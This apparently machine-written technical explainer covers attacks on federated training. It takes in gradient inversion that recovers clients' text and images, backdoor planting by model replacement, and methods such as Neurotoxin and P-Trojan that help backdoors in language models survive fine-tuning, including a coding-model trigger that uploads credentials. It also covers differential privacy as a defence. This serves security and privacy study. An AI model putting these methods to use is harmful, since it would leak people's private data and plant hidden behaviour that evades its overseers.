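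Fort's edits and History Swapping require access to the serving system, or at least to the connection between its machines. An intruder who controls the whole server could rewrite the answer directly, so altering activations is more useful to one who can reach only the stored caches. Fort mentions two other ways to alter activations. Some systems insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, which gives whoever runs the document store direct control over activations. Others turn images into vectors and place them among the text. A user who uploads an image has less freedom than Fort had, because the model's image encoder determines which vectors the pixels become.

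An attacker using HijackKV needs only a customer account, but the attack works only if the service shares position-independent caches between customers. For the attacks on training, the attacker needs only a machine that the project accepts, and one person could register many.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that assigning machines to layers at random can give every group of machines an honest majority, but their bound requires large groups. If a quarter of all machines are malicious and the model has 16 groups of layers, the bound requires about 60 machines for each group of layers to be 99 per cent sure of an honest majority in all of them. The bound is conservative, so fewer might be enough. Their main tests had eight machines per group and fixed the number of malicious ones in each, so they didn't test what happens when an attacker gets a majority by chance.

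## What do federated updates reveal about the data behind them?

Federated clients keep their activations on their own machines, but the updates they send are computed from those activations, so the server can often work backward from an update to the client's data. This is called gradient inversion.

In the toy layer, a client trained on the input x = (1, 0, 2) and obtained the gradient

G = [[0.5, 0, 1], [−1, 0, −2]]

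The client also sends the gradient for the bias, which is δ = (0.5, −1). Each row of G is x multiplied by one entry of δ, so the server can divide the first row by 0.5, or the second by −1, and recover x = (1, 0, 2) exactly. If this is the model's first layer, x is the client's raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph.

### Taking a batch apart

Clients usually train on several examples at once, which mixes their gradients. Suppose the batch also contains the input (2, 0, 0), with δ = (1, 0). The average gradient is [[1.25, 0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0, −1]] and the average bias gradient is (0.75, −0.5). Dividing the first row by 0.75 gives about (1.67, 0, 0.67), a blend that matches neither input.

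Dividing the second row by −0.5 still gives (1, 0, 2), because ReLU set the second output to zero for the other input, so only one example contributed to this row. The server can run that example through its own copy of the model, compute that example's share of the gradient and subtract it. This leaves a weight gradient of [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]] and a bias gradient of (0.5, 0). Dividing the first row by 0.5 then gives the other input, (2, 0, 0).

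*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* describes an attack that repeats these steps until it can make no further progress. To compute an example's share of the gradient, the server needs the example's label, the answer the model was supposed to give. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. Generally, no label does this for a blend of several examples, so the check also stops the server from subtracting an incorrect share and causing errors in later steps.

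The table shows the average share of a batch that the attack recovered when the server did not tamper with the model. The network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
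| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack stops when every neuron that still carries information responds to at least two unknown examples. It tends to recover unusual examples first, because they activate neurons that few other examples activate. In one batch of images, the ones recovered first were darker than the rest. People with unusual data may therefore be the most exposed.

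These results apply to clients that take one gradient step on a small, randomly initialised network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. Many image models start with a convolutional layer instead, a case the researchers leave to future work.

### Setting traps in the weights

A malicious server can choose weights that isolate more of the examples. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues call these trap weights in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021). The server gives each neuron a random arrangement of positive and negative weights, with the positive ones slightly too small to balance the negative ones.

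Suppose a neuron has the weights (0.9, 0.9, −1, −1) and pixel values range from 0 to 1. A grey image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. An image that is bright where the weights are positive, (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), gives 1.04 and activates the neuron. If most images leave the neuron inactive, there is a fair chance that exactly one image in the batch activates it, in which case the server can recover that image by division.

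Boenisch and colleagues used trap weights to exactly recover more than half of the images in batches of 100 from ImageNet, and more than 65 per cent of the film reviews in batches of the same size. The server can send trap weights to one client and the normal model to everyone else, so the shared model still learns its task.

Peeling makes tampering more effective, because a neuron that responds to three examples can reveal the third once the server has recovered the other two. In the malicious version of the peeling attack, the server therefore adjusts the biases so that some neurons respond to one example, others to two or three, and a few to many more. The proportions come from a type of error-correcting code that uses the same step-by-step process to decode messages. Using one batch of similar data to set the biases, the server recovered entire batches of 512 motion-sensor records. Without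 tampering, it recovered less than half of a batch of 128.

### Searching for data that fits

An attacker who can't isolate examples can search for data that would have produced the same gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this approach in 2019 as Deep Leakage from Gradients. The attacker starts with random dummy data and a random label, computes their gradient Ĝ, and adjusts both to reduce

‖G − Ĝ‖²

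The attacker searches for dummy data that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between its gradient and the observed one. Even if the sum reaches zero, the dummy data may not be the client's data. Boenisch and colleagues point out that different batches can have nearly identical gradients and that the search can end in different places depending on where it starts. The search is also slow, and early versions worked only on single examples.

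The method is a poor fit for text because a token can't change by a small amount. For a long time, researchers could recover only short texts from small batches, and only approximately.

### Checking tokens one by one

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) exploits the fixed vocabulary. An attacker who can't search smoothly through all possible texts can still test each token in the vocabulary, if there is a quick way to tell whether it was in the batch.

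The formula for G shows that each of its rows is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs x, with one input from each token in the batch. In the toy batch, both inputs have a zero in the middle, so every weighted sum of them does too. A token with the embedding (0, 1, 1) therefore can't have been in the batch.

The span of the rows is the set of all their weighted sums. Let d be the hidden dimension, the number of entries in a hidden state. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, the span covers only part of the d-dimensional space, so a random embedding has zero probability of lying in it. Under mild conditions, the embeddings of the batch's own tokens do lie in it. Because computers round numbers, the attacker accepts any token whose embedding is close enough to the span.

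The DAGER attack has two stages:

1. The server tests every token in the vocabulary, at every position if necessary, against the gradient of an attention matrix in the first layer.
2. It joins the surviving tokens into sentences, one token at a time, and tests the hidden state of each partial sentence against the gradient of the second layer.

The second stage works because the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT, the attack that recovers prompts from hidden states, relies on the same property. In one test on a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, the first stage reduced GPT-2's 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

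Researchers use ROUGE-1 to score attacks that recover text from federated updates. It measures how many words the recovered and original texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On batches of eight sentences from film reviews, DAGER scored 100 against GPT-2, while LAMP, a search-based attack that also favours fluent sentences, scored 6.8.

### The limit at the hidden dimension

The test stops working once the batch has about d tokens, because the span can then fill the whole space, which lets every token in the vocabulary pass. The next table gives DAGER's range of ROUGE-1 scores over three sets of short texts.

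| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (d = 768) | LLaMA-2 7B (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.0–100 | 99.9–100 |
| 64 | 2.8–100 | 97.9–99.9 |
| 128 | 0–30.3 | 98.2–99.7 |

The abstract claims scores above 99 and batches of up to 128 sentences. At 128 sentences, scores fall slightly below 99 for LLaMA-2 on one of the three datasets and far below 99 for GPT-2 on all three. As batches grow, the attack on GPT-2 fails first on the film reviews, whose longer sentences reach the 768-token limit sooner. The limit applies to the total number of tokens in a batch, so the attack recovered a single 512-token legal text from GPT-2 perfectly.

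Larger models leak more from the same batch because they have larger hidden states. Attacking 128 sentences on LLaMA-2 took more than two hours, which is a short time for an attacker who wants a hospital's records.

Models such as BERT, in which tokens also attend to later tokens, are harder to attack. The attacker can't confirm the start of a sentence without knowing the rest, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly. DAGER scored between 37 and 74 on BERT with eight sentences in the batch.

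### Stealing from other clients

The server sees each client's update separately unless secure aggregation hides it. A client sees only the average gradient, but it can subtract its own part, as in the toy round with two clients. With many clients, this leaves the sum of everyone else's gradients, which usually comes from far more than d tokens.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, get past this limit by peeling. Their attacker follows the protocol and works only with what every client receives:

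1. Find the tokens. If a model has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, the gradient of the input embeddings is zero for every token that nobody used as an input. In one test, this revealed 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
2. Build candidate sentences. In the last layer, each token's row of the gradient contains the hidden states of the texts that came just before that token. The attacker extends partial sentences with the tokens whose rows match best, and gives some preference to sentences the model finds likely.
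3. Check the candidates. The attacker computes the gradient each sentence would have produced. It accepts the sentence if matching traces of at least three of its tokens appear in the sum, all at about the same strength.
4. Subtract the accepted sentences' gradients and start again, until a pass finds nothing new.

In one test on Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, four clients each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes found another 49, and none of the accepted sentences was wrong.

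One attack recovered up to 80.2 per cent of sentences exactly, using gradients from batches with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. The recovered text included names, phone numbers and a home address from the Enron emails, a public collection often used in research. On batches of 64 sentences, the attack took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics card.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no sentence exactly, even below the limit. This result understates DAGER's performance. When a model trains to predict the next token, the last token of a sentence leaves no trace as an input, so DAGER misses it. A sentence recovered in full except for its final full stop therefore counts as a failure.

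When the new attack was tested on 32 longer texts, up to a third of the accepted sentences were wrong when the maximum length reached 96 tokens. Its full version works only on parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J, where the attention and feed-forward parts of a block both take the block's input directly. The feed-forward part's input in the first block therefore depends on a single token, so the attacker can calculate it in advance.

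In most other models, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens before the feed-forward part receives its input. A reduced version of the attack recovered only 38 of about 2,200 sentences from GPT-2, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32.

### More steps between updates

A client's update can still reveal its data when the client takes several training steps before sending it, because all the products δxᵀ in the update come from the same examples. In the first layer, the inputs x hardly change during training, so the span of the total update contains them.

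*DAGER* tested whether a client's text can still be recovered when its update combines many training steps. GPT-2 clients trained on 16 sentences ten times, in batches of four. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the recovered text shares with the original, fell only from 100 to 95.4. The learning rate mattered more than the number of steps, because larger steps change the inputs to the second layer. With a learning rate five times higher, the score was 84.2.

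Boenisch and colleagues also found that trap weights worked equally well when clients trained for several steps. Shrikanth and colleagues describe their attack for one gradient per round, but report the same recovery in 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This would be surprising if the weights moved far between steps, since the attacker calculates every candidate's gradient at the starting weights, but would make sense if they barely moved. The attack in the September 2026 peeling paper has been worked out only for single steps.

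### Training fewer weights

LoRA lowers the limit from d tokens to r, where r is LoRA's rank. One of its two small matrices multiplies the layer's input directly, so that matrix's gradient is still a set of weighted sums of the inputs, but there are only r of them. If the batch has more than r tokens, the span of these sums is too small to contain the individual embeddings, and even the correct tokens fail the test.

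Petrov and colleagues tested rank 256 on batches of four sentences and scored about 95. At rank eight, the same method would fail on anything longer than a short sentence. The gradient of the input-reading matrix starts at zero because the other matrix is initially all zeros, so they trained the model for three passes over the data before attacking it.

This makes low-rank LoRA a useful obstacle to DAGER, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because the client attack had already shown that one method's limits may not apply to another.

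### How many clients are enough?

Adding clients helps hide a client's data from other clients, but not from a server that receives that client's update separately. In tests on Pythia-160M, the attack recovered about 40 per cent of 512 very short sentences, whether they came from many clients or from large batches. It recovered only 8 to 15 per cent when the sentences had up to 16 tokens each, which brought the total number of tokens to about 11 times the model's hidden dimension.

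Suppose each phone in a round trains a model the size of LLaMA-2 7B on ten 16-token sentences. Fifty phones would contribute 8,000 tokens, about twice the model's hidden dimension, while five thousand would contribute 800,000, about 195 times that dimension. The existing attack would probably recover almost nothing from the larger group, but a consortium of a few hospitals fine-tuning on small batches could be well within its range.

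How the server applies the averaged update also affects how much text an attacker can recover. In a first-round test, FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the update according to its size, reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are the same except that one includes a particular person's data and the other doesn't. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

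P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + τ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number τ, usually written δ, is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone took part. If ε is 1, the result can raise that to at most about 73 per cent, ignoring τ. If ε is 8, it can raise it to 99.97 per cent. The formal guarantee is then very weak, although actual attacks may do much worse than it allows.

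Training achieves this by clipping gradients and adding noise. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. Ignoring the biases, the two toy gradients have lengths of 2.5 and 2, so if C is 1, clipping multiplies the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.5. The trainer then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled in proportion to C, to every entry. Because no one person can change the sum by more than C, the noise can hide whether that person took part.

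Clipping alone hides very little. It shrinks the first toy gradient's top row to (0.2, 0, 0.4) and the matching bias entry to 0.2, but dividing the row by the bias entry still gives (1, 0, 2). Shrikanth and colleagues likewise found that clipping made no difference to their attack, while every level of noise they tried reduced recovery to zero.

But the failure of one attack is weak evidence that noise protects the data. DAGER also fails if noise moves the correct embeddings even slightly out of the span. *TIGER* replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a gradual search, which adjusts an embedding until it and the hidden states it produces are as close as possible to the spans of 15 layers. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for an honest-but-curious server attacking Gemma-3-4B, with 16 tokens per text.

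| Noise added to each entry | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | TIGER, 4 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The lowest TIGER scores are probably weak evidence of reconstruction, since texts can share common words by chance. The abstract describes the results as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy, but the experiment only added noise to the gradients. Without a clipping limit, noise of a given size doesn't correspond to any value of ε.

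To measure how noise affects accuracy, the same researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on questions about fictional events. Its accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. At 1, its accuracy was close to that of guessing. They didn't test TIGER between 0.001 and 0.01, where noise might have stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Who adds the noise

A standard formula gives the noise needed to protect one release with an ε of up to 1:

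noise = C × √(2 ln(1.25/τ)) / ε

With C = 1, ε = 1 and τ = 0.00001, the noise level is about 4.8, thousands of times the highest level in the TIGER table. A model can tolerate this much noise only if averaging reduces it.

If 5,000 clients take part and the server adds the noise once, to the sum of their updates, dividing by 5,000 leaves noise of about 0.001 in the average, well below the level that harmed Gemma's accuracy. But the server has already seen the clean updates, so this protects clients only from each other and from people who later use the model. If each client adds the full noise before sending its update, the server can't see the clean version. However, the separate noises cancel only partly, leaving about 0.07 in the average, which is enough to harm accuracy.

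These figures are only a rough guide, because the right clipping limit depends on the model and clipping can itself reduce accuracy. They also cover only one round. Privacy loss accumulates over training, so a longer run needs more noise per round for the same total guarantee.

With only five clients, even noise added by the server would leave noise of about 1 in the average, enough to reduce Gemma's accuracy to chance. A small group of hospitals would do better to protect each patient instead of each hospital, by clipping every patient's gradient separately. The noise in the average then shrinks as the number of patients in the batch grows, but the guarantee no longer hides what a hospital's patients have in common.

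## How does an update change the activations a model computes later?

The products δxᵀ that let a server recover a client's data from an update also determine how the update changes the activations the model computes later. The change is largest for inputs that resemble the client's training data. This helps explain how a backdoor can change the model's answers to inputs containing the trigger without changing its ordinary answers, and why some backdoors disappear after a few rounds of honest training while others last.

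### The effect on one layer

A gradient step changes a layer's weights by

ΔW = −η Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

If the layer later receives an input z, the change in its output is ΔW times z:

Δh = −η Σ δᵢ(xᵢ · z)

The dot product xᵢ · z multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when both inputs have large values in the same places, and zero when they are orthogonal. Each training example shifts the later output in the direction −δᵢ, in proportion to this dot product.

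The first client in the toy example trained on x = (1, 0, 2) with δ = (0.5, −1) and η = 0.1. If the layer receives the same input again, its dot product with x is 1 + 4 = 5, and the output changes by −0.1 × 5 × (0.5, −1) = (−0.25, 0.5). For the input (0, 1, 0), the dot product is zero and the output doesn't change. If the client trains the bias as well as the weight matrix, the output shifts by a further −ηδ = (−0.05, 0.1) for every input.

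Averaging weakens each client's effect. The second client trained on (2, 0, 0) with δ = (1, 0). After the server averages the two gradients, the weight change moves the output for (1, 0, 2) by (−0.225, 0.25). Half of the first client's effect remains, and the second client adds to it because the two inputs overlap.

The formula also applies to a layer's whole training history. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) writes a trained layer's output as the output of its initial weights plus one term for every example it trained on. The underlying mathematics dates from 1964. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result to design networks that store these terms separately and so grow as they train.

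In this sum, no later step deletes an earlier one. A backdoor fades because later terms cancel its effect.

### How a trigger leaves ordinary answers alone

Suppose the trigger is a 1 in the middle entry of the input, which is zero in everyone else's data. The attacker trains the layer to give a wrong answer for (1, 1, 2) and the right answer for (1, 0, 2). At first, training on the poisoned example also changes the output for (1, 0, 2), because the two inputs have a dot product of 5. Training on the clean example then moves that output back toward the right answer.

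Say that over many steps the δs for the poisoned example add up to (2, −2). The ordinary output is back where it started when those for the clean example add up to (−2, 2). The total change for any input z is then

Δh = −0.1 × (2, −2) × [(1, 1, 2) · z − (1, 0, 2) · z] = (−0.2, 0.2) × z₂

where z₂ is the middle entry of z. Inputs without the trigger give exactly the same outputs as before.

The backdoor is now entirely in the middle column of W. Honest examples can change that column, and gradually remove the backdoor, only if their middle entry is nonzero. Other honest examples may still change the layer's outputs, but by the same amount with and without the trigger, so the trigger keeps its effect.

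### How long backdoors last in federated training

Few real triggers have their own input entry, but rare words come close, because clients whose data lacks a word don't change its input embedding. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors in a next-word predictor trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 taking part in each round. Embeddings made up 94 per cent of the predictor's weights.

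One attacker took part in a single round and sent an update large enough that averaging didn't cancel it. The backdoor then worked almost every time, and its success declined gradually over the following rounds. Backdoors with common trigger sentences tended to fade sooner. Even so, a weak one that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" worked for more than 20 rounds. In an image classifier, a backdoor triggered by green cars did worse than one triggered by cars in front of a striped wall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest this was because green cars were more similar to the honest clients' pictures.

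*Attack of the Tails* (2020) extended this to "edge-case" backdoors, which use inputs that are unlikely to appear in training or test data. Such a backdoor may last, but it has fewer chances to affect anyone unless the attacker can supply the input.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, instead looked for weights that honest clients rarely change. Most of the length of an averaged gradient comes from a small share of its entries. Their attacker uses the previous round's gradient to find those entries and leaves the corresponding weights alone. They measured how many rounds a backdoor lasted after the attacker left, counting it as active while it worked more than half the time. In one test on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 67.

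In another test, they shortened the trigger from a three-word phrase to a single common word.

| Words in the trigger | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| 2 | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| 1 | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The ordinary backdoor faded faster as its trigger became more common, as the formula predicts. Neurotoxin showed no such trend, which fits the idea that honest clients mostly change other weights.

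An experiment with noise supports the same explanation. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin relies on weights that honest updates leave alone, and the noise changed those too, so its lifespan fell more. The models were small by current standards, and the largest was a GPT-2 with 120 million weights.

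### When honest training preserves a backdoor

A rare trigger alone doesn't protect a backdoor in a large language model from later fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three coding models. An odd comment in a program triggered the model to issue a command to upload a file of credentials. The backdoor worked every time at first. After 3,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on data without the trigger, it worked between 7 and 20 per cent of the time.

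Zhan and colleagues explain this with an approximation for the whole model. Let B be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works well, and let H be the gradient of the honest task's loss. One honest step gives

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(B · H)

If B · H is negative, honest training weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, honest training strengthens it. For one layer and one example of each kind, with subscripts b for backdoor and h for honest,

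B · H = (δ_b · δ_h)(x_b · x_h)

The overlap between the inputs determines how strongly the honest example affects the backdoor. The errors δ determine whether the example helps or harms the backdoor, at least when the inputs overlap positively. A program with one strange comment is otherwise ordinary, so its activations presumably overlap a great deal with those of honest data. Zhan and colleagues found that B · H was negative in all three models before fine-tuning.

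An attacker can try to change this before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further to strengthen the trigger's effect and make B · H positive. For this they used separate examples of similar work, with none of the later developer's data. The table shows how often each version of the backdoor worked after the developer's fine-tuning and after another 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

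| Weights in the model | Original, after fine-tuning | Original, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the small changes during reinforcement learning could be chance. In a harder test, with the trigger at the first possible place in a task, the original backdoor's success on the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but that could also be chance. Planting the backdoor also cut the number of programming problems this model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, which a developer would surely notice.

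In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared two triggers using the same training method. Their backdoor made a model refuse to answer when the trigger followed a film review. One trigger was made of rare tokens, while the other, called P-Trojan, was made of tokens chosen to make the backdoor's gradients similar to those of the honest task. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning on clean reviews.

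| Model | Rare tokens, before | Rare tokens, after | P-Trojan, before | P-Trojan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan still worked at least 99 per cent of the time after more training on programming and mathematics. That training also included some clean film reviews, a common way to keep a model from losing an earlier skill. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reviews also helped preserve the backdoor. Without them, P-Trojan's success fell to 67 per cent and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88 to 81 per cent.

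Gradient similarity predicted which trigger would last longer, but its sign was a less reliable guide to whether a backdoor would strengthen or weaken. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the backdoor and honest-training gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare tokens. A positive value should mean that honest training strengthens the backdoor, yet the rare-token backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent. Cui and colleagues measured similarity at the last layer's activations rather than across all the weights, and gradients change direction as training continues.

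### Where the one-layer formula breaks down

The formula for Δh is exact for one gradient step on one weight matrix if the layer's input stays the same. Several features of real networks complicate it.

A nonlinearity can keep a change from reaching the next layer. The first client's update alone moves the toy layer's output for (2, 0, 0) from (2, −1) to (1.9, −0.8). ReLU turns both −1 and −0.8 into zero, so the next layer receives only the change in the first entry. A few more updates in the same direction could make the second entry positive, and ReLU would then pass it to the next layer.

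All the layers also change at once. In any layer after the first, the input itself moves from z to z + Δz, and the output changes by

ΔW z + W Δz + ΔW Δz

The formula gives only the first term. In a deep network, the second term can be just as important because it carries the changes from all earlier layers. The update may therefore change the model's answer to an input even if that input is orthogonal to the training data in one layer.

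The update also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients to each step. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes this as a second memory, which stores gradients before they reach the weights. Each step is still a sum of products δxᵀ, but some come from earlier batches, so an attacker's gradient can keep changing the model after the attacker stops contributing.

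Adaptive optimisers such as Adam cause a larger departure because they rescale each gradient entry separately. Adam's first step keeps the sign of every nonzero entry but makes their sizes about equal. The toy gradient [[0.5, 0, 1], [−1, 0, −2]] becomes [[1, 0, 1], [−1, 0, −1]]. The input (2, 0, −1) is orthogonal to the training input (1, 0, 2), so plain gradient descent wouldn't change its output. Adam with the same η changes it by (−0.1, 0.1). The middle column stays at zero, so this step still doesn't weaken a trigger that relies only on an input no honest client uses.

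The neural tangent kernel extends the formula to a whole network. For a network with one output f, a small gradient step changes the output for z by approximately

Δf(z) ≈ −η Σ eᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

Here eᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for example i. The kernel K(xᵢ, z) is the dot product of the gradients of f with respect to all the weights at xᵢ and at z. For a single linear layer without a bias, K is xᵢ · z. In a deep network, two inputs that look different can have similar gradients, and training on one then changes the output for the other.

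This is still a first-order approximation. It treats the gradients as constant during the step, an assumption that fails over long training. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, the backdoor's success dropped soon after the attack, then rose again after the attacker had left. They think the attacker's small steps had led the model into a narrow region of weights where the backdoor worked, and that honest training moved it out of that region and later back to weights that also contained the backdoor.

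Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the backdoor's loss, which is how quickly the loss gradient changes as the weights change. Neurotoxin's backdoors had lower curvature than ordinary ones, so the same change to the weights should weaken them less.

### What fine-tuning does to activations

Researchers can also measure activation changes directly by running the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Each had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game.

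They used 10,000 samples of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the samples. If fine-tuning affected only inputs similar to its training data, these averages should have contained almost no information about the fine-tuning.

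The average differences in activations reflected the training topic. When the researchers translated them into tokens, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant to that topic, depending on the kind of fine-tuning and the model. The effect was even clearer when they added a difference to the hidden states while the model wrote. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on financial advice began writing about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

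The researchers then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Given the differences and five questions to put to the models, it identified the general topic for 91 per cent of them. Without the differences, it identified the topic for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. It got most of the specific details right for 30 per cent of the models when it had the differences and 1 per cent when it didn't. These scores measure how readable the shifts were, not how large they were, and they don't show that the shifts could predict a model's answer to a particular prompt.

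The formula for Δh may explain why unrelated text was affected. Hidden states from different texts often share a large component, so the dot products xᵢ · z may be positive even when the topics differ. If all the training examples have a common theme, many of their δs will point in similar directions and add up, whereas the δs from varied examples would partly cancel.

Two of the paper's experiments fit this explanation. In the first, mixing in one sample of ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning samples substantially reduced the readable traces. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 usually failed to identify even the general topic, although some models also learned their false facts less well. In the second, broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chat models left few or no traces.

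Minder and colleagues also tested whether the shift affected the models' predictions by replacing the part of each hidden state that lay along the shift with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but no more than after similar replacements in other directions. The shift therefore seems to be a form of overfitting that helps predictions on the training topic and can make them somewhat worse elsewhere.

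A backdoor's effect on activations may be visible only when the trigger is present. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activations produced by each input. It caught 99 per cent of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger but also flagged 10 per cent of clean ones, so most of its alarms would be false if triggers were rare.

Minder and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, not federated updates. Averaging updates from thousands of phones combines many topics, so the effect may resemble that of their mixed training data, and the activations may reveal little. When a few hospitals fine-tune a model on one disease, the training is closer to narrow fine-tuning. A server that receives each hospital's update separately could apply it to its own copy of the model and compare the activations, which might reveal the topic of the hospital's data even if gradient inversion failed.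 But the models in the mixing experiments had trained on 40,000 narrow samples, and a single round of federated training may change the activations too little for this to work.

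## What can a participant achieve by sending poisoned updates?

The server in federated learning averages whatever updates it receives, so a malicious client can send updates that don't come from honest training. Attackers do this either to make the model worse for everyone or to plant a backdoor that affects only inputs they choose.

Sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor, which can go unnoticed until someone uses it. An operator who tests the model after each round will see sabotage as a drop in accuracy and can go back to an earlier copy.

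### Poisoning the data or writing the update

An attacker may control a client's data but not its software. For example, someone could mislabel scans in a hospital's records and let the hospital's computers train on them as usual. The resulting update reflects the false labels, but it is about as large as an update trained on correct ones.

Someone who controls the software can write the update directly, so they can send any update that poisoned data would produce and others that no data would. This gives them much more power, because averaging dilutes an update of ordinary size and they can send a larger one. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* that mislabelled data had little effect on the shared model, even when a client had about as many mislabelled examples as correctly labelled ones.

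### Overwriting the shared model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this dilution with a method they call model replacement. Let θ be the current weights and uᵢ the change that client i sends. If the server averages n changes equally, the new weights are

θ' = θ + (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The attacker trains a private copy of the model, with weights X, that contains the backdoor and still does its normal task well. Sending the difference X − θ would move the shared model only 1/n of the way to X. The attacker therefore multiplies it by n:

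u = n(X − θ)

The average then gives

θ' = X + (1/n) × (sum of the honest changes)

Late in training, the honest changes point in many directions and mostly cancel, so the shared model becomes nearly identical to the attacker's.

Suppose n is 100, one weight is 0.50 in the shared model, and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. If the honest changes cancel out, sending 0.30 moves the weight to only 0.503, while sending 30 moves it to 0.80. If the honest changes instead add up to 0.4, sending 30 moves it to 0.804, which is still close to the target. But early in training, the other 99 clients might all send changes of 0.1, and the weight would then end up at 0.899. The attack therefore works best on a model that has almost finished training. Backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in the first rounds soon disappeared.

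### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 2.7 million weights and on the Reddit word predictor. The image backdoor made the classifier label cars as birds if they had a particular feature, such as racing stripes. The attacker included only 20 backdoor images in each training batch of 64 so that the model would keep its normal skills.

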